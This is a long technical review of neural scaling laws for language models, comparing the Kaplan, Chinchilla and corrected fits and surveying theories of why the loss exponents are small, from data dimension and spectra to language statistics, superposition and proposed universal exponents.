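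Hoffmann and colleagues found that Kaplan's team had recommended too little data. With ten times the compute, Kaplan's team recommended training a model 5.5 times larger on 1.8 times as much text, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about 3.2 times. One reason for the difference is that Kaplan's team reduced the size of the training steps on the same schedule in every run. The loss partway through a long run is higher than the loss of a run planned to end there, so training on less text looked less effective than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the two rules by training a model close to the size each recommends, using 10²¹ operations per model. The model based on their rule, with 2.8 billion parameters, beat the one based on Kaplan's, with 4.7 billion.

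This correction also nearly removes the contradiction. If data grow as the square root of compute, Kaplan's data formula allows the loss to fall with compute at an exponent of 0.0475, close to the 0.050 that the compute formula requires.

### The floor, and a corrected fit

Hoffmann and colleagues used more than 400 training runs to estimate the irreducible loss E, the lowest loss their formula allows, at 1.69. They noted that their exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data were below the ½ they took from theory, and urged developers to find methods that would raise the exponents.

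*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found errors in how Hoffmann's team had fitted their formula. Besiroglu's team did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a published graph, working out each run's model size and compute from its position and its loss from its colour. The published formula fitted these runs badly and implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had trained on 20. This was because Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the fitting program stop too early, and because their paper had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28. One of the original researchers confirmed the first mistake, which also explained the paper's very narrow error margins. Margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

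The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with Chinchilla and with two other methods in the original paper. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) had already obtained similar numbers from Hoffmann's runs on a collection of web text, assuming that the two exponents were equal. The compute exponent in the table assumes that developers divide each budget optimally.

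| Fit | Floor E | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data | Exponent for compute | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2022), before rounding | 1.69 | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.155 | 88 times |
| Web text (2023) | 1.87 | 0.353 | 0.353 | 0.176 | 51 times |
| Corrected (2024) | 1.82 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.178 | 49 times |

### A million times the compute, or fifty

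Kaplan's exponent of 0.05 means that halving the total loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. Halving only the reducible loss, which excludes the part that no model can remove, takes about 90 times the compute on the original Chinchilla fit and about 50 times on the corrected fit. The Chinchilla figures are compatible with Kaplan's because they describe a different quantity.

If the reducible loss follows a power law, the total loss falls more and more slowly as it approaches the floor. At any point, the measured exponent for the total loss is the exponent for the reducible loss multiplied by the reducible share of the total loss. The next table applies this to the corrected fit.

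| Total loss | Share still reducible | Apparent exponent for total loss | Fall in total loss from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 55% | 0.097 | 18% |
| 2.5 | 27% | 0.049 | 9% |
| 1.97 (Chinchilla) | 8% | 0.014 | 3% |

At a loss of 2.5, the corrected fit gives almost exactly Kaplan's exponent. By the same fit, an efficiently trained model reaches that loss with about a billion parameters and 24 billion tokens, which is near the top of the range that Kaplan's team studied. The exponents agree only near that loss. Halving the loss from 6 to 3 takes a million times the compute on Kaplan's curve, but about 1,200 times on the corrected fit, if we extend it down to models that small. The two teams used different text and split it into different tokens, so the curves don't have to match exactly.

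The formulas differ much more for large models. Under a pure power law, enough additional compute can always halve the loss again, but with a floor of 1.82, no amount can halve a loss of 2.5. A forecaster estimating the effect of a million times more compute therefore needs to decide which loss to predict.

Including the floor also brings the measurements closer to theory. With the theoretical exponent of 0.5 for both parameters and data, halving the error would take 16 times the compute. The corrected fit requires 49 times the compute, which is still steep but only about three times the theoretical figure. Kaplan's fit requires about a million times the compute, or about 65,000 times the theoretical figure. The corrected estimate is sensitive to the floor, which researchers can't observe and have to infer from how the curve bends. For example, Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.23 on the original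 fit and 0.16 on the corrected one.

### A minimum from theory, and the benchmarks

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, instead asked how much compute developers had used to improve on standard tests. They first estimated a rough theoretical minimum for compute, defining performance as one divided by the error. They assumed that the exponent for data is 0.5 at best, and argued that a flexible network needs parameters in proportion to its data. Training compute must then grow at least as the fourth power of performance, which again means at least 16 times the compute to halve the error. The true minimum can be lower, because the exponent for data can be 1 when a perfect rule exists.

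"The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" collected results from 1,058 papers to measure how compute grew with performance in practice. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, compute grew as about the ninth power of performance (95 per cent confidence interval 7 to 13.9), so halving the error took about 500 times the compute. The power was 7.7 for question answering and around 50 for translation, object detection and finding names in text. At a power of 50, halving the error would take about 10¹⁵ times the compute.

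These figures probably overstate the compute required. They compare systems that different teams built by different methods, and compute explained only 43 per cent of the variation on ImageNet. The formula also leaves out the lowest achievable error, so returns appear to worsen as systems approach it. Controlled experiments by Hestness and colleagues suggest that images require less compute than these figures imply. Error fell as the 0.309 power of the data, while the best model size grew as the 0.573 power. If compute is proportional to parameters times images, it grew as about the fifth power of performance, and halving the error took about 34 times as much compute.

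Thompson and colleagues extrapolated their trends and concluded that progress would rapidly become unaffordable unless methods became much more efficient. They were right that progress would keep depending on compute, but too quick to conclude that the cost would stop it. Forethought cites estimates that training compute has risen about fourfold each year, and developers have been willing to pay for these increases. Better methods have also cut the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of three each year, compared with the past gain of a factor of ten every three years, or a little over two each year, that Thompson and colleagues had estimated.

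### Whether small exponents put reliability out of reach

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, use the small exponents to argue that language models can't become reliable enough for science. They compare the models with Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity by random sampling. Its exponent is 0.5, so cutting the error tenfold takes 100 times the computation, which scientists already consider a heavy demand. Coveney and Succi round the exponents for language models up to 0.1, at which a tenfold cut takes 10¹⁰ times the resources. At Kaplan's 0.05 for compute, it takes 10²⁰ times. They claim that improvement will require too many resources to continue, not that more resources have begun to make models worse. Their example is GPT-4.5, which cost users 15 to 30 times as much as its predecessor GPT-4o but, in their assessment, brought no substantial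 gain in mathematics or science.

The arithmetic is correct, but a tenfold cut in Kaplan's loss isn't a sensible target. No model can reduce a loss of 2.5 to 0.25 if most of it comes from randomness in the text. The corrected Chinchilla fit implies that cutting the reducible loss tenfold takes about 400,000 times the compute. That is a huge increase, but it is 25,000 times smaller than 10¹⁰.

A more serious problem is that loss doesn't measure mistakes. Coveney and Succi acknowledge this, calling the loss a "pseudo-metric" and noting that slight errors in predicting the next word often don't matter. A model can split its probability between "so" and "thus" at the start of a sentence and still get the calculation right. The predicted returns also depend heavily on how error is measured. Extrapolating from the Baidu experiments on image networks, one finds that cutting the error tenfold would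 take about 1,700 times the data if only the best guess counts, but about 110 times if any of five guesses may be right. To forecast the rate of factual or mathematical errors, one would have to measure how that rate scales.

Coveney and Succi's argument also covers only models that answer directly, not reasoning models, which use more computation for each answer. They see promise in systems where a language model proposes solutions and another component checks them. Suppose a model gets half of its answers wrong, and a checker accepts every right answer and rejects 90 per cent of the wrong ones. Only about 9 per cent of the accepted answers are wrong, even though the model's loss hasn't changed. The argument is stronger where answers are hard to check, because the developer depends on the model itself to make fewer mistakes.

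### Whether better methods change the exponent

A better method that changes only the constant in a scaling law saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If it increases the exponent, the saving grows with scale, because each halving of the error takes a smaller increase in compute. Toby Ord argues in his essay for Forethought that progress so far has changed only the constant. A year of better methods cuts the compute required to a third, but it still grows as the 20th power of accuracy, which he defines as one divided by the loss.

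Changes in the constant can still matter greatly to forecasters. On the corrected fit, if training compute grows fourfold each year, halving the reducible loss takes about 2.8 years. If better methods also cut the compute needed to a third each year, effective compute grows twelvefold and the halving takes about 1.6 years. But keeping up that rate requires a new discovery every year, while a larger exponent would shorten every later halving without one.

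The earliest evidence supports Ord. Hestness and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.066 for two quite different designs for predicting words, one of them the *LSTM*, which processes text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. Changing the training method for a model that predicted characters lowered its error by about 5 per cent but hardly affected the exponent (0.094 with one method and 0.095 with the other).

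These experiments didn't include transformers, which have since replaced LSTMs in most language models. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs did as well as transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones, which suggests that transformers make better use of long passages. But they compared models with the same number of parameters, not the same compute, so their result doesn't show whether the exponent for compute changed.

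Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how loss falls with compute in LSTMs and transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. For the reducible loss, which is the loss minus an estimated floor of 1.9, they found exponents of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. Halving the reducible loss would therefore take about 31,000 times the compute with an LSTM and about 1,700 times with a transformer. Within the range tested, the transformer's advantage grew as loss fell. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

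Most other improvements had the same effect at every scale. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed several changes developers had made since 2017 in a modern transformer, such as the way the network encodes each word's position, the exponent barely changed. All the improvements they tested, including the switch from LSTMs, gave a combined saving of about 8 times on a small model, compared with the 22 times expected from multiplying the separate savings.

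Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute between parameters and data is a less obvious case because it requires no new kind of network. But a developer who keeps following Kaplan's rule adds too little data, and the data term eventually dominates the loss. On the corrected fit, the exponent for compute would then approach about 0.10 instead of 0.18, and halving the reducible loss would take about 1,100 times the compute instead of 49. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the compute saving from Chinchilla's rule has stayed below tenfold over much of the range developers use, but it increases with scale.

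They then extrapolated to the compute developers used in 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold total saving relative to an LSTM. The switch to transformers and the Chinchilla rule made up 88 per cent of it, measured on a logarithmic scale. If this is right, much of what looks like a steady stream of discoveries is the growth of compute, which increases the savings from two older discoveries. It would also mean that Ord's claim holds for most of the changes since 2017 but not for the most important one. The weakness of this evidence is the extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and a small error in either exponent would grow enormously over so many orders of magnitude.

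### Better data, and better algorithms

Hestness and colleagues found no change to a network that improved the exponent, and suggested changing the data instead. Learning theory gives a reason to expect this to work. The predictions of 1 and 0.5 assume that examples arrive at random, and as a learner improves, most random examples give it no new information. For the cutoff on a number line, the guarantee of at most 1 per cent error required about 530 random examples. A learner that can choose which numbers to have labelled can start in the middle and halve the remaining range with each label, so seven labels are enough, and halving the error again takes one more.

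Sorscher and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to neural networks in *Beyond neural scaling laws*. They argued that if a developer can rank examples by how much a network learns from them and discard the redundant ones, the error can fall faster than any power law in the number of examples kept. They also found faster improvement than a power law in experiments with image networks. This is probably the best reason to doubt that the measured exponents are fixed. But good rankings are hard to produce and require extra computation, and language models may not improve in the same way.

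*Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality*, a LessWrong post, uses sorting to explain how a reliable scaling law can coexist with a much better method. It imagines a world where companies invest billions in machines that sort lists by inserting items one at a time into their correct places. This takes about n² steps for n items, so the length of list that a machine can sort grows as the square root of compute. The trend holds over a dozen orders of magnitude. Sceptics keep wrongly predicting that the machines will never sort lists of a given length, but they are right that the approach is wasteful, because other algorithms need only about n log n steps. With a trillion steps, insertion sort can sort about a million items, and an n log n method about 29 billion.

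The sorting analogy shows that a smooth trend describes the method that produced it and doesn't limit other methods. It doesn't show whether a better method for learning language exists. Computer scientists have found faster sorting algorithms and proved that no method based on comparing items can do much better than n log n, but they have done neither for language learning. Ord cites the human mind as evidence that better methods are possible, since people learn to think without reading the whole internet.

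Some replies to the post accept that language models are inefficient but deny that this matters much. One commenter writes that developers need only the first affordable method that exceeds human abilities, not the most efficient one. Another says that models only need to improve enough to help fix their own flaws. A third worries that the need for resources will outgrow the economy before that happens. These commenters disagree more about how capable a system has to become than about how much scaling improves it.

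### Slopes that change with scale

The Chinchilla curve of total loss against compute bends when both axes are logarithmic. A floor on the loss produces this kind of bend even if the reducible loss follows a perfect power law. Ord thinks the bend shows scaling that is worse than a power law, but it isn't evidence that returns on the reducible part are getting worse.

Hoffmann and colleagues found another bend that the floor doesn't explain. The best model size grew more slowly with compute among large models than among small ones, whereas a formula with fixed exponents gives a straight line on logarithmic axes. Projections from very small models therefore differed from those based on larger ones. Exponents also differ between studies of different-sized models. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for small transformers, about half the 0.178 of the corrected Chinchilla fit,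 which comes from models up to hundreds of times larger. Differences in the text, the training and the assumed floor may account for some of this gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local description of the experiments behind it and warns against using it as a universal theorem.

Developers also create bends by choice. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, training on 20 tokens per parameter minimises the loss for a fixed training budget, but a company that will run a model many times may prefer to train a smaller one on much more text, because it is cheaper to use. On the corrected fit, training a 7-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 140 billion cuts its reducible loss by 28 per cent, compared with 34 per cent if the extra compute were divided optimally between model size and text. A further tenfold increase in text cuts it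 by only 17 per cent, because the model's size has become the main limit. Looking only at such models would wrongly suggest that the returns to compute were collapsing.

More recent studies have mostly confirmed the even division between parameters and data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is proportional to compute raised to the power (α − β)/(α + β), where α is the exponent for parameters and β the exponent for data. With each tenfold increase in compute, the ratio falls by about 6 per cent on the corrected fit but rises by about 22 per cent on the original. *Agentic Large Language Models* still gives the original fit's division alongside the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, though the two are inconsistent.

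The even division also holds for diffusion language models, which start from masked or noisy text and refine it over several passes. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) finds that their parameters and data should grow at the same rate, but that the best model for a given budget is smaller than under the Chinchilla rule and trains on 2.2 to 6.7 times as much text. The even division doesn't show whether the loss falls faster, because it results whenever the exponents for parameters and data are equal, whatever their size.

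The exponents for the loss seem to depend on what the model is learning. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained transformers on progressively simpler versions of language. They generated the text with language models of four, two and one layers, and finally with a model in which each word depends only on the one before. The exponents changed steadily as the language became simpler. A developer who switches from training on web text to code or mathematical proofs therefore can't assume that the old exponent still applies. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best division between parameters and data was almost the same for code as for web text, but that division depends only on the ratio of the two exponents, so both could have changed in proportion.

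## Theories of why the measured slopes are so shallow

On the corrected Chinchilla fit, halving the reducible loss takes about seven times the parameters and seven times the data, while classical learning theory suggests two to four times the data. Several groups have tried to derive the measured exponents instead of just fitting them. Most trace the exponents to the data, but some trace them to the network and its training. The difference matters for forecasting because training on different data could change an exponent that comes from the data, but developers would have to build or train networks differently to change one that comes from the network.

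### Dividing up the data

A network that has seen enough examples can estimate the answer for a new input from nearby ones. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from this idea. Suppose the inputs fill a cube in d dimensions with sides of length 1, and the network divides it into N smaller cubes, with N proportional to its number of parameters. Each small cube has a side of length

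s = N^(−1/d)

If the network gives one constant answer in each small cube, its error is roughly proportional to s. A sloping straight-line approximation is better because it misses only the curvature, which leaves an error proportional to s². Networks built from ReLUs compute functions made of such straight pieces. Their squared error is therefore proportional to s⁴, or

N^(−4/d)

The loss on text should have the same exponent, because when predicted probabilities are slightly wrong, the excess loss grows as the square of the discrepancy. Halving the error takes twice as many parameters in 4 dimensions, 8 times as many in 12 and about 5,800 times as many in 50.

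Here d is the *intrinsic dimension*, the number of independent ways the data vary that matter for the task. A photograph may have a million pixels, but if a set of photographs shows one object on a turntable, and only the object's angle and the lamp's brightness change, those two numbers describe each picture. Each picture is a point in the space of possible pixel values, and researchers call the set of these points a *data manifold*.

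The theory would be circular without a separate way to measure d. Sharma and Kaplan estimated d from the network's internal activity, by comparing each data point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second distance is more than μ times the first with probability μ^(−d). For example, the second neighbour is at least 10 per cent further away than the first for about 83 per cent of points in 2 dimensions, but for less than 1 per cent in 50 dimensions.

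The theory's predictions held up well on artificial tasks. Sharma and Kaplan trained "student" networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs, and the exponents closely matched 4/d. When they added the outputs of a three-input teacher and a six-input teacher that used separate inputs, the exponent matched a dimension of six, not the combined nine. The part with the highest dimension therefore sets the slope if a network can split a task into independent parts.

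Results on real data were mixed. A small network's exponent on CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, was consistent with its measured dimension, but the trends on three other image datasets were less clear. For language, Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 for parameters implies a dimension of about 53, while Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension of more than 90 in the smallest version of GPT-2. They consider this compatible with the theory because any special structure in the data can make the loss fall faster than 4/d implies, but a formula that gives only a minimum exponent is much less useful for forecasting.

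The measurement is also uncertain. The method is fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions and usually underestimates higher ones. When Sharma and Kaplan used tokens from a single passage instead of many different texts, they measured a dimension of only about 7, so one number may not describe language at every scale.

Accounting for irreducible loss makes the theory agree less well with measurements. The argument concerns the reducible loss, for which the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.348 implies a dimension of 11 or 12. A dimension of 90 would imply an exponent of only about 0.04. The theory gives a plausible reason for small exponents, but it doesn't predict the exponent measured for language.

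### Why some experiments find an exponent of 1

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues extended the argument to data in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021). If a very large network fits all its training examples, its error on a new input depends on how far away the nearest example is. That distance shrinks as D^(−1/d), so error should fall with data at the same small exponent as with parameters. Bahri and colleagues call this *resolution-limited* scaling, because the error comes from dividing the data too coarsely.

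They contrast it with *variance-limited* scaling, which has an exponent of 1. Suppose a small network has far more examples than parameters. More data can't help it represent a more complicated function, but they reduce the effect of which examples happened to be in the training set. The variance of an average over D examples falls as 1/D, and so does the gap between the network's loss and the loss it would reach with unlimited data, regardless of the data's dimension. Similarly, if a network is already much wider than its small training set requires, the gap between its loss and the loss it would reach with unlimited width falls as one over its width (the number of units in each layer).

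Bahri and colleagues tested both predictions. They tested the one for data by training networks with about a thousand parameters on much larger sets of examples, and the one for width by training very wide networks on about a hundred examples. The exponents were close to 1 for several kinds of network and dataset. In a deep network of fixed depth, the number of parameters grows as the square of width, so an exponent of 1 for width means an exponent of ½ for parameters.

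Even with an exponent of 1, returns soon run out, because the exponent describes how fast the loss approaches a floor. If a model is too small to achieve a loss below 3, doubling its data can at best halve the distance to 3. Getting below 3 requires a larger model, and the small resolution-limited exponent then applies again. Bahri and colleagues consider the resolution-limited regime closer to how developers train networks in practice.

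They also merged the 100 categories of an image set into fewer, broader ones, which did not visibly change the exponent for data. Adding random noise to the images, however, had a strong effect on it. At least for these networks, the slope seems to depend more on the structure of the inputs than on how finely the labels divide them.

### How quickly the important patterns run out

Data can also be described as a sum of patterns. In photographs, broad changes in brightness account for much of the variation and fine textures for much less. The *spectrum* lists each pattern's share of the variation, from largest to smallest. Suppose the i-th share is proportional to i^(−(1+a)), where a is a positive constant. After a model has learned the first k patterns, its remaining error is then roughly proportional to k^(−a), as with skills in the quantization model.

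For *linear models*, which add up fixed features with adjustable weights, researchers can derive the whole learning curve this way. A common example is the *random-feature model*, a network whose hidden layers keep their random starting values while training adjusts only the output layer. Barkeshli and colleagues cite several papers, including one by Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), that derive power-law losses from power-law data in linear models. They also note that natural images have power-law spectra. Bahri and colleagues found that the exponents for data and parameters in random-feature models both matched the decay of the spectrum.

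The theories based on the spectrum and on the dimension mostly describe the same difficulty in different ways. Doubling the level of detail doubles the number of wave patterns needed in one dimension, but multiplies it by 2^d in d dimensions. High-dimensional data can therefore have a very long list of patterns whose importance declines slowly. Bahri and colleagues show that for smooth functions, this slow decline again gives an exponent proportional to 1/d.

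Real networks can also change their features during training. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, worked out when this improves the exponent. They describe a task's difficulty by a number β, which is small if the answer depends heavily on patterns to which the untrained network gives little weight. With fixed features and a large enough network, the error falls with the number of training steps t as t^(−β). If the network can strengthen the features that prove useful, the error falls as

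t^(−2β/(1+β)) when β is less than 1

For harder tasks, learning features nearly doubles the exponent. If β is 0.1, the exponent rises from 0.1 to 0.18, so halving the error takes about 45 times as many training steps instead of about 1,000 times as many. For tasks with β above 1, learning features doesn't change the exponent. Bordelon and colleagues consider values below 1 more typical of real data. Their experiments with networks that fit curves and classify images support this difference between harder and easier tasks.

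In their model, training changes the strength of the existing features but can't add new ones, so the exponent for parameters stays the same. This limits the gain from feature learning. If the exponent for parameters is 0.15 and β is 0.1, feature learning raises the exponent for compute from 0.06 to about 0.08. Halving the error then takes about 4,600 times the compute instead of 100,000, so the slope is still shallow.

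Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, use a similar theory to attribute small exponents to redundancy, by which they mean a spectrum that declines slowly. For a learner with fixed features and noisy data, they give the exponent

2s/(2s + 1/β)

Here s measures how smooth the target function is, and β, which must exceed 1, now measures how steeply the spectrum declines. The paper's printed assumption is that the shares fall as i^(−1/β), which would make the spectrum flatter as β increases, but the derivation of this formula works only if they fall as i^(−β).

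Even with this correction, redundancy alone can't account for a small exponent. If s is ½, the formula gives an exponent of at least ½ for every permitted β. An exponent of 0.37 requires s to be below about 0.3, so the target must also be rough. Bi and Calhoun also found that when a dataset mixes several sources, the source with the flattest spectrum eventually determines the slope. This could matter for choosing training data, because making the other sources less redundant would not improve the slope.

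### Predicting the exponent from text

Dimensions and spectra are hard to define for language. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) instead uses two measurable properties of text. Its theory applies when data are the limiting resource, and it assumes that additional data help mainly by letting a model use words from further back in the text.

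The first property is how strongly tokens are correlated at a distance of n positions. For every pair of tokens, Cagnetta and colleagues compare how often the two occur n positions apart with how often this would happen by chance. The strength of the main pattern in these differences falls roughly as n^(−β), where β is a new constant measured from the text. In a sample of P tokens, random variation is of the order of 1/√P. A model can therefore detect correlations only up to a distance n* at which the signal is as weak as the noise:

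n* ≈ P^(1/(2β))

The second property is the *conditional entropy*, the uncertainty that remains about the next token when an ideal predictor knows the previous n tokens. As n increases, this approaches a minimum, and the excess over the minimum falls roughly as n^(−γ). If a model makes good use of all the context up to n*, its reducible loss is proportional to (n*)^(−γ), which equals

P^(−γ/(2β))

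The predicted exponent for data is therefore γ/(2β). Cagnetta and colleagues tested this prediction on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories generated by language models, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Decay of correlations, β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Decay of conditional entropy, γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted exponent for data | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
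| Data needed to halve the reducible loss | About 42 times | About 140 times |
| Agreement of the measured exponent, with 95 per cent intervals | Overlap for up to 10 of the first 12 points | Overlap for all 8 points |

On TinyStories, doubling the usable context takes about 3.4 times the data and removes about 20 per cent of the reducible loss. The slope is shallow because distant words are hard to learn from and don't help much.

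A more detailed test supports the mechanism. Cagnetta and colleagues measured separate learning curves for predictions from different lengths of context. Longer contexts needed more data before the loss improved. When they rescaled the data axis by n^(2β) and the loss by n^(−γ), the curves nearly coincided. This is stronger evidence than a match between two exponents, because the theory has to correctly predict how much data is needed before the loss improves for many context lengths at once.

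Making this prediction still requires one well-trained network. Most long sequences of words appear too rarely for anyone to measure conditional entropy directly by counting them, so the researchers estimated γ from the predictions of their best-trained networks. Several kinds of network gave similar values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text rather than of the network.

The tests also covered only a few tens of tokens of usable context, whereas current models can take in more than 100,000. On WikiText, the correlations followed one power law up to about 32 tokens and another beyond that, so the exponent could change with more data. The theory assumes that the network quickly learns to use whatever context is within reach. Cagnetta and colleagues confirmed this for contexts of up to 12 tokens, but expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and models with fixed features.

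The predicted exponents are about half the 0.366 of the corrected Chinchilla fit. One reason may be that the predictions and the fit are based on different text. Another may be that the rescaling treats the loss floor, the entropy that would remain with unlimited context, as negligible. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the Pythia models' losses, leaving out the floor nearly halved the exponent.

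### Power laws without power laws in the data

The explanations so far that use a spectrum or language statistics all depend on there being a power law in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues showed that the loss can follow a power law without one. They trained small transformers to predict the next point in sequences generated by moving along randomly chosen links in a random network of 8,192 points and about 53,000 links. Every point had a similar number of links, and correlations in the sequences decayed exponentially, so neither followed a power law.

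The loss fell as a power law, with an average exponent of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. Exponential curves fit the results much worse. So an observed scaling law doesn't by itself show that the data contain power laws.

Random graphs may account for the straight line on a log-log plot, but the experiment doesn't explain why the slope is so shallow for language models. At these exponents, halving the reducible loss takes only about 2 times the parameters and 2.5 times the data. The task amounts to learning a table of probabilities, and counting how often each move occurs would give an exponent of 1 for data, as in variance-limited scaling. The exponents also depended on the network of points. With 1,000 points and 5,000 links, they were 0.67 for parameters and 0.68 for data.

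### Too many features for the available space

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, or a *vector*, whose length is the model's *width*. A model may have to represent 50,000 tokens and many more concepts with a width of only a few thousand. If the number of these features it represents exceeds its width, their vectors must overlap, which researchers call *superposition*.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied superposition in a simple network that compresses a long list of features into m dimensions and is trained to reconstruct it. With weak superposition, the network represents the most common features accurately and leaves out the rest. If feature frequencies fall with rank as i^(−α), with α above 1, the loss falls as m^(−(α−1)), as in the quantization model, so the slope depends on how quickly feature frequencies fall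 in the data.

With strong superposition, the network represents every feature, but each one interferes with the others. For random unit vectors in m dimensions, the average squared overlap is 1/m. Even the best arrangement of 50,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions has a squared overlap of about 0.001 between some pair. Doubling the width m roughly halves the squared overlap, so the loss falls as 1/m regardless of the features' exact frequencies.

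Liu and colleagues tested this with 10,240 features, controlling superposition with a training setting that shrinks the vectors or pushes them towards a standard length. When feature frequencies fell as i^(−1.2), weak superposition implied an exponent of 0.2, so halving the loss would take 32 times the width. Strong superposition brought the exponent close to 1, so halving the loss would take about twice the width. Only strong superposition gave power laws when the frequencies followed an exponential or a straight line.

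The rule fails when frequencies fall very steeply. Most of the loss then comes from rare features that the network represents poorly, and the loss exponent grows with α again. Token frequencies in ordinary text have an exponent near 1, which is within the range where Liu and colleagues expect the loss to scale as 1/m.

They also examined four families of language models and found strong superposition. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that their fitted exponent for width was 0.91 ± 0.04, but cautions that a match with the theory doesn't establish the mechanism. They measured superposition in the part of the model that turns its final vector into token predictions, and the loss could depend on width for other reasons.

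The more recent *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) studies a model that predicts each token only from the one before it and represents tokens by fixed random vectors. In this model, the effect of width does depend on the data, through the exponent of the word frequencies, and the predicted curves closely match experiments on two collections of real text. A limit on representation therefore doesn't always make the scaling exponent independent of the data. That independence may depend on whether the network can learn its vectors.

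### The case for universal exponents

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combine the superposition result with two others and propose that current language models all share the same exponents. Different data and designs would change only the constants in front. Their formula for the loss is

L = L₀ + a/τ^(1/3) + b/m + c/ℓ

Here L₀ is the floor, τ is training time (the number of steps, weighted by their size), m is width, ℓ is the number of layers, and a, b and c are constants.

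The term for time comes from *softmax*, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. When the next token is nearly certain, the scores must keep growing to bring its probability closer to 1, but the gradient shrinks as the prediction improves. Liu and Gore argue that, for a wide range of data, this makes the term fall only as training time to the power −1/3. The depth term is based on the assumption that many layers make similar small corrections, so their errors partly average out. Averaging ℓ independent estimates reduces squared error as 1/ℓ.

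The familiar scaling laws follow from this formula. The number of parameters, N, is about 12m²ℓ, and the best shape keeps width and depth in proportion, so each grows as the cube root of N. This gives an exponent of 1/3 for parameters. If every training step uses new text and the training settings are comparable, time is proportional to data, so the exponent for data is also 1/3. Compute is best used by increasing parameters and data by the same factor, which gives an exponent of 1/6 for compute. Halving the reducible loss therefore takes 8 times the parameters and 8 times the data, or 64 times the compute, compared with 49 times on the corrected Chinchilla fit.

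This is close for a theory that doesn't adjust any exponent, but the agreement is less decisive than it looks. Data with an intrinsic dimension of 12 would also give 1/3. In their main comparisons with the Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer models, Liu and Gore fixed the exponents in advance and fitted only the constants. This shows that those exponents are compatible with the losses, but doesn't rule out others. They got better evidence by letting the time exponent vary for four Pythia models, which gave values between 0.31 and 0.37. Pythia provides weaker evidence for the width and depth exponents because its models cover a limited range of sizes.

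Other measurements are harder to reconcile with universal exponents. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on web text and found an average exponent of 0.51 for data. They also refitted the Chinchilla results separately for each model size and mostly got exponents between 0.3 and 0.6. For parameters, their two-layer models had an exponent of 0.35. This is below the range of ½ to 1 that should result at fixed depth if loss is proportional to 1/m, where m is the width, because some parameters grow in proportion to width and the rest as its square. These models may be too small for the simple formula to hold, but the measured exponents do not look fixed.

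It is also uncertain how the terms combine. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that formulas with separate terms for model size and data give systematic errors when data are very scarce or when a small model trains on a great deal of text. Adding a term for the interaction between model size and data reduced the average percentage error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Liu and Gore claim only that their separate terms hold for large, well-trained models. But developers often train small models on a great deal of text, so this limitation affects practical forecasts.

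### What could make the slope steeper

The explanations suggest different ways to improve the exponent.

| Explanation | What sets the exponent | What could improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Data dimension | How many independent ways the relevant data vary | A representation with fewer dimensions, or a task that splits into simpler parts |
| Spectrum | How quickly the importance of patterns declines | Data with a steeper spectrum, or learning better features for hard tasks |
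| Language statistics | How quickly correlations and conditional entropy decay with distance | Text with different statistics, or a learner that can use distant words sooner |
| Universal exponents | Softmax, overlapping vectors and averaging across layers | A network or training method that changes one of these mechanisms |

Switching from web text to code or scientific data could make the slope steeper or shallower under the data-based theories, but would mostly change the constants under the universal theory. If the exponent for data is 1/3, halving the constant in the data term would still lower the loss as much as training on eight times the data.

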